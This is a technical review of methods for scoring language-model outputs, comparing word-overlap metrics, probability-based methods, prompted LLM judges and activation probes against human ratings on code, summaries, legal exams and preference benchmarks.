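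A method's cost depends on how many calls it makes and how long they are. To score 150 answers, a single prompt takes 150 calls and ChatEval takes 600. G-Eval with sampling generates 3,000 short outputs, though one request can return all 20 samples for an answer. BatchEval takes 75 calls because it runs 15 batches through five rounds, but each call is long. Yuan and colleagues report that BatchEval costs, on average, 64% as much as the best competing judges, which used 20 samples per text.

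The table gives the default settings. A "pass" is one run of a text through a model without generating anything.

| Method | Reference answer | Access to the model | Passes or calls per answer | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore, MoverScore | required | internal vectors | 2 short passes | no |
| GPTScore | optional in the paper, required in the code | probabilities of prompt tokens | 1 pass, or 2 with the code | no |
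| FFLM | not needed, but requires the source | probabilities of prompt tokens | up to 5 passes | no |
| Single prompt | optional | text only | 1 call | if the prompt asks for one |
| G-Eval | optional | text, or probabilities of generated tokens | 20 samples, or 1 call with probabilities | no, the form asks for scores only |
| BatchEval | optional | text only | 5 calls, each shared by 10 answers | short analysis |
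| ChatEval | optional | text only | 4 calls | transcript of the debate |

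## Which family agrees best with human raters?

Wang and colleagues compared the three families on the same answers to three coding tasks. Prompted judges on large models agreed best with people about code translation, but did only about as well as word-overlap metrics on code generation and worse on code summarization. Methods that use embeddings or the probability of the text beat the best word-overlap metric only once, by a negligible margin. These differences may partly reflect model strength, because the prompted judges ran on much stronger models. When Microsoft researchers tried two of the families on the same models, the gap between them was far smaller.

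### The comparison on code

Wang and colleagues took 50 instructions from public datasets for each of three tasks: translating a program into another programming language, generating a function that fits a description and uses certain existing functions, and writing a short summary of what a piece of code does. Three models, picked at random from a pool of 12, answered each instruction, giving 150 answers per task and 450 in total. The 12 were code models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, much smaller than the two strongest judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5.

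Many of the reference summaries were wrong, so Wang and colleagues selected new items and checked each one by hand. The code generation dataset gave only the names of the functions to use, and the resulting code was almost impossible to grade. They switched to items with at most five such functions and had GPT-4o write a short description of each.

Two people who knew the programming languages scored every answer from 1 to 5, with the instruction and the reference answer in front of them. They rated two qualities before giving an overall score. The average of their two overall scores is the human score against which every method is compared.

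The word-overlap metrics were BLEU, ROUGE-L, ChrF++, METEOR (which matches single words and penalises scattered matches) and CrystalBLEU (which ignores the most common sequences in code). BERTScore and MoverScore used UniXcoder, an open model of code and text, while GPTScore and FFLM used davinci-002. GPT-4o judged with a single prompt and also within G-Eval and BatchEval. DeepSeek-V2.5 and the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite judged with a single prompt only. Wang and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, alongside Llama 2 and Mixtral, the general models they were fine-tuned from.

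The table gives Pearson correlations with the human score, multiplied by 100. For the first three families, it gives the correlation for the best method on each task.

| Family | Model | Reference answer in the input | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | none | yes | 34.23 (ChrF++) | 65.55 (METEOR) | 47.01 (ROUGE-L) |
| Embedding-based | UniXcoder | yes | 32.49 (BERTScore) | 47.35 (MoverScore) | 29.44 (MoverScore) |
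| Probability-based | davinci-002 | GPTScore only | 34.77 (GPTScore) | 45.42 (GPTScore) | −8.71 (FFLM) |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | no | 79.11 | 57.02 | 23.15 |
| Single prompt | DeepSeek-V2.5 | no | 70.27 | 68.51 | 18.10 |
| Single prompt | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | no | 46.26 | 28.28 | −17.47 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4o | no | 77.14 | 63.05 | 26.19 |
| BatchEval | GPT-4o | no | 81.32 | 63.04 | 22.46 |
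| Fine-tuned | Auto-J, 13B | no | 14.43 | 38.92 | −4.92 |
| Fine-tuned | Prometheus 2, 47B | no | 39.25 | 40.33 | −17.14 |

The prompted judges clearly beat the other methods only on translation. The programs come from a website that collects solutions to the same problem in many languages, and the Python solution may work very differently from the C solution. A faithful translation of the C program can therefore share little text with the Python reference, which hurts every method that measures resemblance to the reference. The prompted judges instead compare the translation with the original C program.

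On generation, the reference is much more informative because the hard part is calling the right functions with the right arguments, so a correct answer shares much of its text with the reference. METEOR reached 65.55, while plain GPT-4o reached only 57.02. DeepSeek-V2.5 was the only judge to score higher than METEOR, by three points.

No method worked well on summarization. The answering models often explained the code step by step when asked to state its purpose, and the judges gave such explanations high scores. For example, GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a summary that people rated 2.75. The summary listed class names, error handling and a debugging counter, although Wang and colleagues consider one sentence enough: "The method iterates over a directory stream and filters out non-directory files". Word-overlap metrics give long explanations low scores because little of their text appears in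 a short reference. These metrics may be measuring length as much as quality, and a baseline that counted words would have been useful.

LLM judges can do well on code summaries. In *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, Robinson and Kummerfeld gave an LLM the code and asked for one overall score. This worked at least as well as earlier metrics, with or without a reference summary in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' sample probably contained an unusual number of accurate but overlong summaries, which a judge that favors detail will misjudge.

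G-Eval and BatchEval added little to plain GPT-4o. The largest gains were 2.21 points on translation (BatchEval), 6.03 on generation (G-Eval) and 3.04 on summarization (G-Eval). G-Eval was slightly worse than plain GPT-4o on translation, and BatchEval was slightly worse on summarization.

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 5 to 16 points over the base model on translation and generation, but Prometheus 2 did worse than its base model on summarization. Both fine-tuned judges remained far behind GPT-4o on translation and generation. Neither was trained on much hard code. The −1 for unusable output may also have lowered their scores, and Wang and colleagues did not apply it to G-Eval.

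### Do human-like scores mean human-like judgment?

Wang and colleagues also plotted the distribution of each method's scores. On a common scale from 0 to 1, scores from human raters, GPT-4o, G-Eval and DeepSeek-V2.5 peak between 0.6 and 0.8, while those from ChrF++ and MoverScore peak much lower. They conclude that the methods that agree most with human raters also have the most human-like score distributions.

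The paper's best judges had human-like score distributions, but such a distribution is only loosely linked to agreement with people. Prometheus 2 had a fairly human-like distribution on translation and generation and still agreed poorly with human raters. ChrF++ gave much lower scores than people did but correlated with them at 0.65 on generation, better than any method running on GPT-4o. A human-like distribution matters when using a fixed pass mark, but it is weak evidence that the judge gives its high scores to the right answers.

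Embedding-based methods score much like the word-overlap metrics, with Spearman correlations between them of up to 0.81 on translation and 0.80 on generation, so contextual vectors added little to plain word matching here. The four judges on large models correlate with one another at 0.83 to 0.91 on translation, but with human raters at only 0.62 to 0.74. Three of the four use GPT-4o, which explains part of this. But even the lowest correlation between two judges is higher than any judge's correlation with people, so the judges must share some scoring tendencies that the human raters lack.

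### How near is "near-human"?

Wang and colleagues describe the best results on translation and generation as near-human. Their two human raters correlated with each other at 0.86 on translation, 0.80 on generation and 0.74 on summarization. The best judge's 0.81 on translation looks close to the raters' figure, and its 0.69 on generation is lower but still looks reasonable.

But the human figure is the correlation between two people's ratings, while the other figure is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average of two people's ratings. Averaging cancels some of each person's noise, so almost any sensible rater will correlate better with the average than with either individual. A fair baseline would be the correlation between a third person's ratings and the average of the first two people's.

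Nobody collected a third set of ratings, but it is possible to estimate the result. Suppose that all raters' scores have the same variance, set to 1, and that every pair of raters correlates at $r$. The covariance between the third rater and the average of the other two is then $r$, and the variance of that average is $(1+1+2r)/4=(1+r)/2$. The correlation is therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(h_3,\ \frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right)=\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

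For translation this gives $0.8586/\sqrt{0.9293}$, or 0.89. For generation it gives 0.84.

A third person is not the upper limit, since that person's scores also contain noise. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that any predictor can reach with averaged ratings. Call the average rating of an item $Y$. The perfect predictor gives each item its expected rating, $\hat Y$, which is the average that an unlimited supply of similar raters would settle on. Its correlation with the ratings actually collected is

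$$\rho_{\text{perfect}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}}$$

The denominator is the variance of the average ratings, computed directly from the data. The numerator is that variance minus the noise that remains in the averages. Cumlin estimates this noise by dividing the disagreement among each item's raters by the number of raters. With two raters of equal variance, the variance of the average is $(1+r)/2$ and the remaining noise is $(1-r)/2$. The difference is $r$, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$.

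Cumlin checked the method on four datasets of speech, films and music by splitting the ratings in half. If the formula is right, the square of the ceiling calculated from one half should predict the correlation between the halves. For one set of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the observed correlation was 0.801. Cumlin recommends at least three ratings per item, so the two-rater ceilings in this table are rough.

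| Task | One rater with the other | Third rater with the average (estimate) | Perfect predictor with the average (estimate) | Best prompted judge with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Generation | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Summarization | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

"Near-human" describes the results on translation fairly if a gap of 0.08 counts as near, but it overstates the results on generation. Noisy human scores don't explain the failure on summarization, because a perfect judge could have reached about 0.92.

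Narayanan measured the fair baseline directly for SummEval's three experts. Averaged over four qualities, one expert's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the other two, while the best Qwen2.5 model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of all three. The experts had seen each other's first scores, which probably raised their correlation. The gap also varies by quality. On consistency with the source article, the expert reached 0.93 and the model 0.61, but on relevance both reached 0.59. Even the relevance comparison slightly favours the model, because Narayanan correlated its scores with an average of three experts rather than two. With an average of two, the same formulas would put the model's correlation at about 0.56.

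### How precise are the figures?

With 150 answers per task, each correlation is uncertain. The usual method for calculating a confidence interval converts $r$ to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For plain GPT-4o on translation, $r=0.79$ gives $z=1.07$, with a 95% margin of $\pm1.96/\sqrt{147}=\pm0.16$. Converting back to $r$ gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.84. This is probably too narrow, because the 150 answers respond to only 50 instructions, and answers to the same instruction are not fully independent.

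G-Eval's 0.77 and BatchEval's 0.81 both lie inside that interval. Because all the methods scored the same answers, testing the difference between two of them directly is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. Even so, if the scores of BatchEval and plain GPT-4o correlate at 0.9, BatchEval's lead on translation is only about one standard error. The six-point gain on generation is closer to the threshold for statistical significance. Either framework may improve modestly on a single prompt, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

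The gap of more than 40 points between prompted judges and every other method on translation is far too large to be due to chance, but the three-point gap between DeepSeek-V2.5 and METEOR on generation could easily be a chance result.

Comparing families by their best method on each task also favors those with more entries. BatchEval led the prompted judges on translation, DeepSeek-V2.5 on generation and G-Eval on summarization, but a developer has to choose a method before seeing the human scores. Plain GPT-4o would have scored 79, 57 and 23 on the three tasks, in that order, while ROUGE-L, which is free, would have scored 29, 58 and 47.

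### Is it the family or the model?

Each family ran on different models, so differences between the families could come from the models. The results on code hint that they mostly do, because asking for a judgment in words works well only with a strong model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite received the same kind of prompt as GPT-4o but scored only 28 on generation, well below BERTScore, MoverScore and GPTScore. Llama 2, also with a prompt, scored 1 on translation.

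Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Evaluating the Evaluator* by using the same model in two ways, though the models they tested are now old. They scored each text by its perplexity given only the task description, then prompted the same model to rate the text from 1 to 5. Neither method had a reference answer, which removes another difference between the families. They used eight datasets with human ratings, covering summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems, with 34 quality criteria in total. They tried three prompts, from a bare request for a quality score to a full rubric, and averaged 20 sampled scores each time.

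The table gives average Pearson correlations with the human ratings. The prompting column shows the best of the three prompts, which gives prompting a small advantage.

| Model | Perplexity | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | not available | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not available | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.352 |
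| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | 0.266 |

Within a single model, the two families differ by less than 0.08. Prompting scores higher for three models and perplexity for two, one of which was fine-tuned for evaluation. Switching from the best open model to GPT-4-Turbo adds 0.10, so for these models at least, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of family.

Agreement with human raters varies widely with what the judge has to rate. On criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, correlations averaged 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting. The gap was widest for readability, where perplexity reached 0.73 and prompting at most 0.34. Perplexity did much worse than prompting on Topical Chat, a set of conversations (0.19 against 0.43), and on step-by-step reasoning problems (0.16 against 0.39). It was close to useless for rating whether a chatbot's reply used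 the facts it had been given, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. As in the blood pressure example, a predictable sentence can be irrelevant or false.

Perplexity's correlation with human ratings of harmlessness was exactly 1.000, which looks like an accident. Real ratings almost never produce that value unless there are only two or three of them, since any two points lie on a straight line. A tiny sample therefore seems a more likely explanation than safety training, which Murugadoss and colleagues suggest. Without harmlessness, perplexity averages 0.47 over the other six text criteria that they list separately, while the three prompts average between 0.42 and 0.45. Perplexity's small lead rests mainly on readability and fluency.

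Perplexity was not available for GPT-4-Turbo, but even with the vaguest prompt the model reached 0.41, higher than any other model's perplexity did. On logical correctness it reached 0.68, while Llama 3 70B reached 0.34 and gave high scores to most of the wrong answers. Anyone with access to the strongest model of the time had little reason to use perplexity, except perhaps to check fluency cheaply.

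Low probability can still help identify bad answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tests how well a log-probability threshold separates right from wrong answers to mathematical and common-sense questions. Raising the threshold helped quickly while it was below −2.5, but the relation was not linear, and the paper recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than to find the best one. This fits the results for perplexity, because garbled text is improbable, while the most probable of several competent answers is often just the most conventional.

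### What the reference answer changes

Wang and colleagues' prompted judges were not given the reference answers that the human raters saw. This may have helped the judges on translation, because the references were misleading, but it probably hurt them on generation.

*CodeJudge* (2024) tested how well a plain GPT-3.5 judge could decide whether a program was correct, with and without a correct reference program in the prompt. Removing the reference lowered its accuracy from 76% to 65% on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages, and from 53% to 40% and 66% to 42% on two harder sets. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and a stronger judge that can solve the problem itself should depend less on a reference. Still, a reference might have put the prompted judges well ahead of METEOR on generation.

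*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to exam problems in German law, where students must apply a statute to the facts of a case in a set order of steps. Three reviewers each graded 45 of the solutions, 30 by people (half of them with AI help) and 15 by language models, without knowing where each came from. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions with a ten-part rubric and the reference solution in its prompt. The reviewers also had the reference solution.

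The judge's grades correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, compared with 0.72 for METEOR, 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE. Nagl and colleagues computed MoverScore for only 22 solutions, where it reached 0.85 and the similarity of whole-text embeddings reached 0.32. On the 15 solutions written by language models, the judge's correlation fell to 0.64, below METEOR at 0.78 and MoverScore at 0.85. These samples are too small to rank the methods. The 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.94 for MoverScore on the 22 solutions, and from about 0.60 to 0.86 for the judge's 0.76. Still, this judge showed no sign of the large lead that prompted judges had on code translation, even though it is two years newer.

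The subject matter probably explains much of this. German exam solutions follow a template and cite the same statutes, so a good solution shares a lot of text with the reference. The reviewers also graded with a rubric that refers to the reference solution. The word-overlap metrics still correlated with the human grades after Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, so length does not fully explain the correlation.

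The judge does better when compared with individual graders. Legal grading is noisy, and the highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100. Nagl and colleagues put the reliability of the reviewers' average at 0.84. If that figure refers to an average of three reviews, a fourth reviewer would correlate with that average at about 0.73, so the judge, at 0.76, did as well as another person would have. By this standard, GPT-5.4-mini was closer to human performance on law exams than GPT-4o was on code generation, although METEOR nearly matched it.

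Even this result depends on who wrote the solution. In the alternative annotator test, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0.6 on human-written solutions and 0 on model-written ones. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 solutions, far fewer than the test needs, but the drop is a concern because LLM judges mostly grade model-written text.

Other recent results also depend on the task. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) compares judges and metrics on statistics problems, where a correct solution can take many forms. Every LLM judge had a much higher Kendall correlation with human scores than any traditional metric, including BLEU and BERTScore. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.125, which is very weak, though negative as expected, since low perplexity should go with high quality. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tests 13 judges on developers' preferences in realistic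 settings such as code completion and editing. The judges include general models, specialised judges and reward models, which give a numerical score instead of writing a verdict. Even the best agreed with developers only 6–18% above chance. Developers' intentions are often unclear from the code alone, and a newer judge can't recover information that is missing from the prompt.

A prompted judge on a strong model is the best default when a good answer can take many forms. If good answers tend to share their wording with a reference, METEOR or ROUGE is worth running first, because an LLM judge may add little.

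### Where probabilities catch what judges miss

Probability-based methods do have one clear advantage in recent work, on small errors. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted judge's explicit quality scores with the program's log-probability on HumanEval-X, without reference answers.

The explicit judges, especially the larger ones, did well on programs that language models had written, and log-probability did worse. Fedrushkov and colleagues then made a minimal change to each of the benchmark's own correct solutions. The explicit judges failed to tell the correct programs from the altered ones, while log-probability consistently separated them.

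This may be because a bug in a single token barely changes a program's average log-probability. Consider a correct program of 100 tokens and a copy in which "less than" has become "less than or equal to". If the model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.05, their logarithms differ by 2.48, which changes the average over the program by only about 0.025. Two correct programs in different styles could easily differ by ten times as much, so log-probability is a poor guide to which of two unrelated programs is better. When two programs are nearly identical, the other tokens' contributions cancel and this small difference determines which program scores higher, whereas an explicit judge that gives whole numbers may well give both a 5.

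Another possible explanation is that a model's training data included the solutions to HumanEval-X, which has been public for years. The model would then assign a low probability to any altered token, whether or not the change broke the program. The right control is a change that doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), built such a control for explicit judges. In their main test, eight LLMs judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The most common reason a judge passed a faulty function, in 37% of the cases they examined, was that it overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly required. The judges also underrated the correctness of human-written code, and some objected to parts of Java's standard library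 because the definitions were not in the prompt.

Crupi and colleagues tested whether the correct verdicts were more than luck. They took 332 correct functions and added two variants of each, one with a bug and one with a harmless change, such as swapping two independent statements. The same three versions would make a good test for log-probability. If the score fell as much for the harmless change as for the bug, it would be reflecting unfamiliar text rather than errors.

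## Is a model's internal state a better guide than its written verdict?

Fedrushkov and colleagues' results on altered programs suggest that a model may have information that its written verdict leaves out. Researchers can look for this information by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. On pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges, a probe agrees with people far more often than the judge's written verdict does. On most other comparisons the probe's advantage is small, and getting it usually requires human labels as well as access to the model's internals.

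### How a linear probe works

A linear probe predicts human labels from a weighted sum of the activations. The model stays frozen, so neither its weights nor its verdicts change. For a judge that compares two answers, the procedure is:

1. Run the judge on its usual prompt and stop just before it writes a verdict.
2. Save the activations at that position. Most researchers use the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to.
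3. Repeat this for pairs of answers where people have already chosen the better one.
4. Fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum is high when people preferred the first answer and low when they preferred the second.
5. Test the probe on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

With $\mathbf h$ for the activations, $\mathbf w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe's prediction is

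$$P(\text{people prefer the first answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b)}}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, 0.8 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and no constant. The weighted sum would be 1.1 and the probability 0.75. In a real judge the vector has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on a few hundred labels could easily fit noise. Researchers limit this by penalizing large weights or compressing the vector first.

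High accuracy on new pairs shows that the activations contain information about what people prefer, but not that the judge uses this information to reach its verdict.

### A benchmark built to fool judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. The pairs are meant to have an objectively better answer, and expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference data. In the other 319, which are adversarial, the wrong answer tends to look better.

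For the largest adversarial group, Zeng and colleagues matched each instruction with a similar but distinct one from the same dataset. The correct answer was a weak model's response to the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a stronger source's response to the similar one. If the original instruction were to name a drug that lowers blood pressure, the wrong answer might be a polished paragraph about how such drugs work. They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair of answers, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand.

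Because of this filter, any judge that resembles the 2023 version of ChatGPT should do badly on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4, a stronger model from the same year, still averaged 73% with a plain prompt.

### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest study of probes on judges. It tested 50 open judges from 21 model families, with 0.36 to 47 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks of paired answers. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. Averaging the two results gives an order-averaged verdict, which cancels out any preference for the answer shown first.

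They fitted two kinds of probe. The residual-stream probe compresses the activations to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each. The lens probe applies the model's own output layer to every intermediate layer, which gives the preference the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The probe then learns one weight per layer, so it has only 41 parameters for a model with 40 layers.

The table shows the share of pairs on which each method agreed with the human label, averaged over the judges. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only answer lengths and, like the probes, is trained on labels from the same benchmark.

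| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Residual-stream probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
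| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.721 |

On LLMBar, the verdicts were worse than chance, while the probe was right on 85% of pairs. Averaging the verdicts over both answer orders made them slightly worse there, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers.

The order-averaged verdict is the fairer baseline, since the probe also uses both orders. The probe beats it by about 0.10 on average, and most of that lead comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On the other six benchmarks, the probe averages 0.669 and the order-averaged verdict averages 0.644.

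### Does the probe only measure length?

Always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799 on adversarial LLMBar, so the probe could have learned little more than to detect length. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by removing from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The residual-stream probe then scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they trained it on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

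So the probe detects something besides length, but surface features account for much of the headline figure. In LLMBar's largest adversarial group, a weak model wrote the right answers and a stronger source wrote the wrong ones. A probe trained on such pairs could take another shortcut by recognizing the weak model's style, which the nine features may not fully capture.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a test that makes such shortcuts less likely. They trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones, so the probes could not have learned rules peculiar to the adversarial pairs. Both the probes and the prompted judges did worse on those pairs, but with Llama 3.1 70B the probes' performance fell less on all but one adversarial subset.

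Their method also works without labels. They complete each prompt twice, once with "Choice 1" as the better answer and once with "Choice 2", and subtract one activation vector from the other. This cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. They also subtract the average vector for each ending to remove the effect of the digits themselves. The supervised probe is a logistic regression on the differences. The unsupervised probe takes the direction in which the differences vary most, assuming that it reflects the model's judgment. This direction has no sign, so someone still has to decide which end means "Choice 1".

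Maiya and colleagues tried this on 15 models from four families. On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8, higher than prompting the same models. On six other datasets, covering text quality and common sense, the unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Position bias doesn't explain the gap, because the prompted baseline averaged over both answer orders. The unsupervised probes also used no human labels, so labels don't explain their advantage either.

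### The cost in labels, and the comparison with fine-tuning

Supervised probes need labels from the kind of data they will judge. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted a probe on LLMBar and used it on RewardBench 2, agreement fell by 0.29. Probes fitted on other judges' activations raised an unseen judge's agreement by 0.08 on LLMBar, but slightly lowered it on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which uses probes to estimate how uncertain a judge's verdict is, warns that a probe may need retraining after its judge is retrained, because retraining can change the judge's activations.

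Unsupervised probes transfer better across datasets than supervised ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes scored 0.76 on SummEval regardless of which of the other five datasets they were trained on, while the supervised probes ranged from 0.58 to 0.77.

Anyone with labels could instead use them to fine-tune the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two options for four judges on three benchmarks, with the same 256 labels for each. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

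| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.550 |
| Probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| LoRA | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 | 0.724 |

The probe recovered about half of LoRA's average gain. It did worse than the written verdict on the safety pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, and neither method helped on JudgeBench.

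In one study, retraining all of a judge's weights worked less well than fitting a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels and fitted a lens probe on the same labels. On 590 new pairs, the original judge scored 0.700, the fine-tuned judge 0.659 and the probe 0.753. Fine-tuning lowered the judge's accuracy on safety pairs from 0.716 to 0.569. Without those pairs, the fine-tuned judge scored 0.715, compared with 0.690 for the original and 0.781 for the probe. They used default settings for the fine-tuning and do not claim that a probe would beat a well-tuned judge.

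Maiya and colleagues, however, found that supervised probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models of all three sizes when given equal training data. The type of probe may explain part of the difference in results. Theirs used the full vector of activations, while the lens probe in the LoRA comparison used only one number per layer. The tasks also differed. It is still unclear whether probing or fine-tuning makes better use of a few hundred labels, although a probe takes much less compute to fit and much less space to store.

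### Where the verdict loses information

Mukherjee and Sitaram also replaced activations in 41 judges with those from a second run in which the two answers were swapped, and recorded the earliest layer at which this flipped the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network, whereas the lens did not reveal the final verdict until about 91%. Much of the decision therefore seems to form in the middle layers.

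Biases can also be traced to specific parts of a model. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Length bias lay along a single direction in the model's internal state. Removing that direction left agreement with human labels unchanged, so removing a bias does not by itself make the verdict better.

The same model also gives systematically different scores when it must answer "True" or "False" instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) study why in *Judge Circuits*. They found that different judging tasks share a small set of internal components, which feed a separate and fragile output pathway for each format.

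If the middle layers contain a better judgment than the last one, a judge could use them directly. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, do this with a method called LAGER, which needs no separate classifier. At the position where the judge would write its score, LAGER applies the output layer to every layer's activations. This gives each possible score $s$ a logit $z_l(s)$, a raw value that the model would normally convert into a probability, at each layer $l$. The method adds up the logits with a weight $w_l$ for each layer, converts the totals to probabilities and takes the mean:

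$$z(s)=\sum_{l=0}^{L}w_l\,z_l(s)\qquad P(s)=\frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{z(s')}}\qquad \text{score}=\sum_s s\,P(s)$$

Suppose the last layer's logits for scores of 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 3 and 2, and a middle layer's are 2, 2 and 0. The last layer alone gives a mean score of about 4.2. If the two layers are weighted equally, the combined logits are 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and the mean falls to 3.9. The weights can be equal for all layers, or they can be set once for each model using a small set of human-scored answers.

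Lai and colleagues tested six open models on three benchmarks in which people had scored single answers. With tuned layer weights, LAGER raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.386 for the written score to 0.484 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.519 to 0.570 for Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their last-layer probabilities, as G-Eval does, gave 0.429 and 0.495. With equal weights, LAGER did almost as well as with tuned weights for both Llama models, but for InternLM3-8B it reached 0.436, below the G-Eval method's 0.468. Tuning the weights raised it to 0.501.

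### When the judge scores one answer at a time

Reading activations tends to improve more on the verdict when length is a better predictor of the human label. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight benchmarks, the lens probe's gain over the verdict had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of a length-only classifier. They suggest using a probe only when that classifier's accuracy reaches about 0.75. This threshold is based on the three benchmarks above it, so it is a rough guide at best.

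A judge that grades a single answer against a rubric cannot prefer one answer over another because it is longer or comes first. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore predicted that probes would not help in this setting, and tested this on two sets of human rubric scores for answers in Indian languages. On the first set, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probe's. On the second, it was 0.013 for the judges' and −0.053 for the probe's.

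This only weakly supports their prediction. All four correlations are close to zero, so both the judges and the probes failed. The result is consistent with the written verdict losing no information from the activations, but it is equally consistent with the activations containing nothing useful about these answers, or with 80 labels being too few to detect any useful information.

LAGER's gains are evidence that a model's internal state can help in judging single answers. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found more evidence on SummEval in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, score summaries on four qualities with a five-level rubric. They then trained probes on 1,280 expert ratings and tested them on 320 more. The probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' scores did in seven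 of the eight combinations of model and quality, although the two gains on relevance were within the noise. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.639 for the score and 0.557 for the probe.

The gap was widest for fluency, where alpha rose from −0.419 to 0.558 for Gemma 3 and from −0.106 to 0.600 for Qwen 3.5. The rubric may have caused some of the gap, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every SummEval summary is in lower case. A judge following it will mark down summaries that the experts considered fluent, and a probe trained on the experts' ratings can correct for this. Haldar and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from the labels alone by fitting a similar model to the judges' output. That helped, but the probes on activations still did better.

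### What this means for output-based methods

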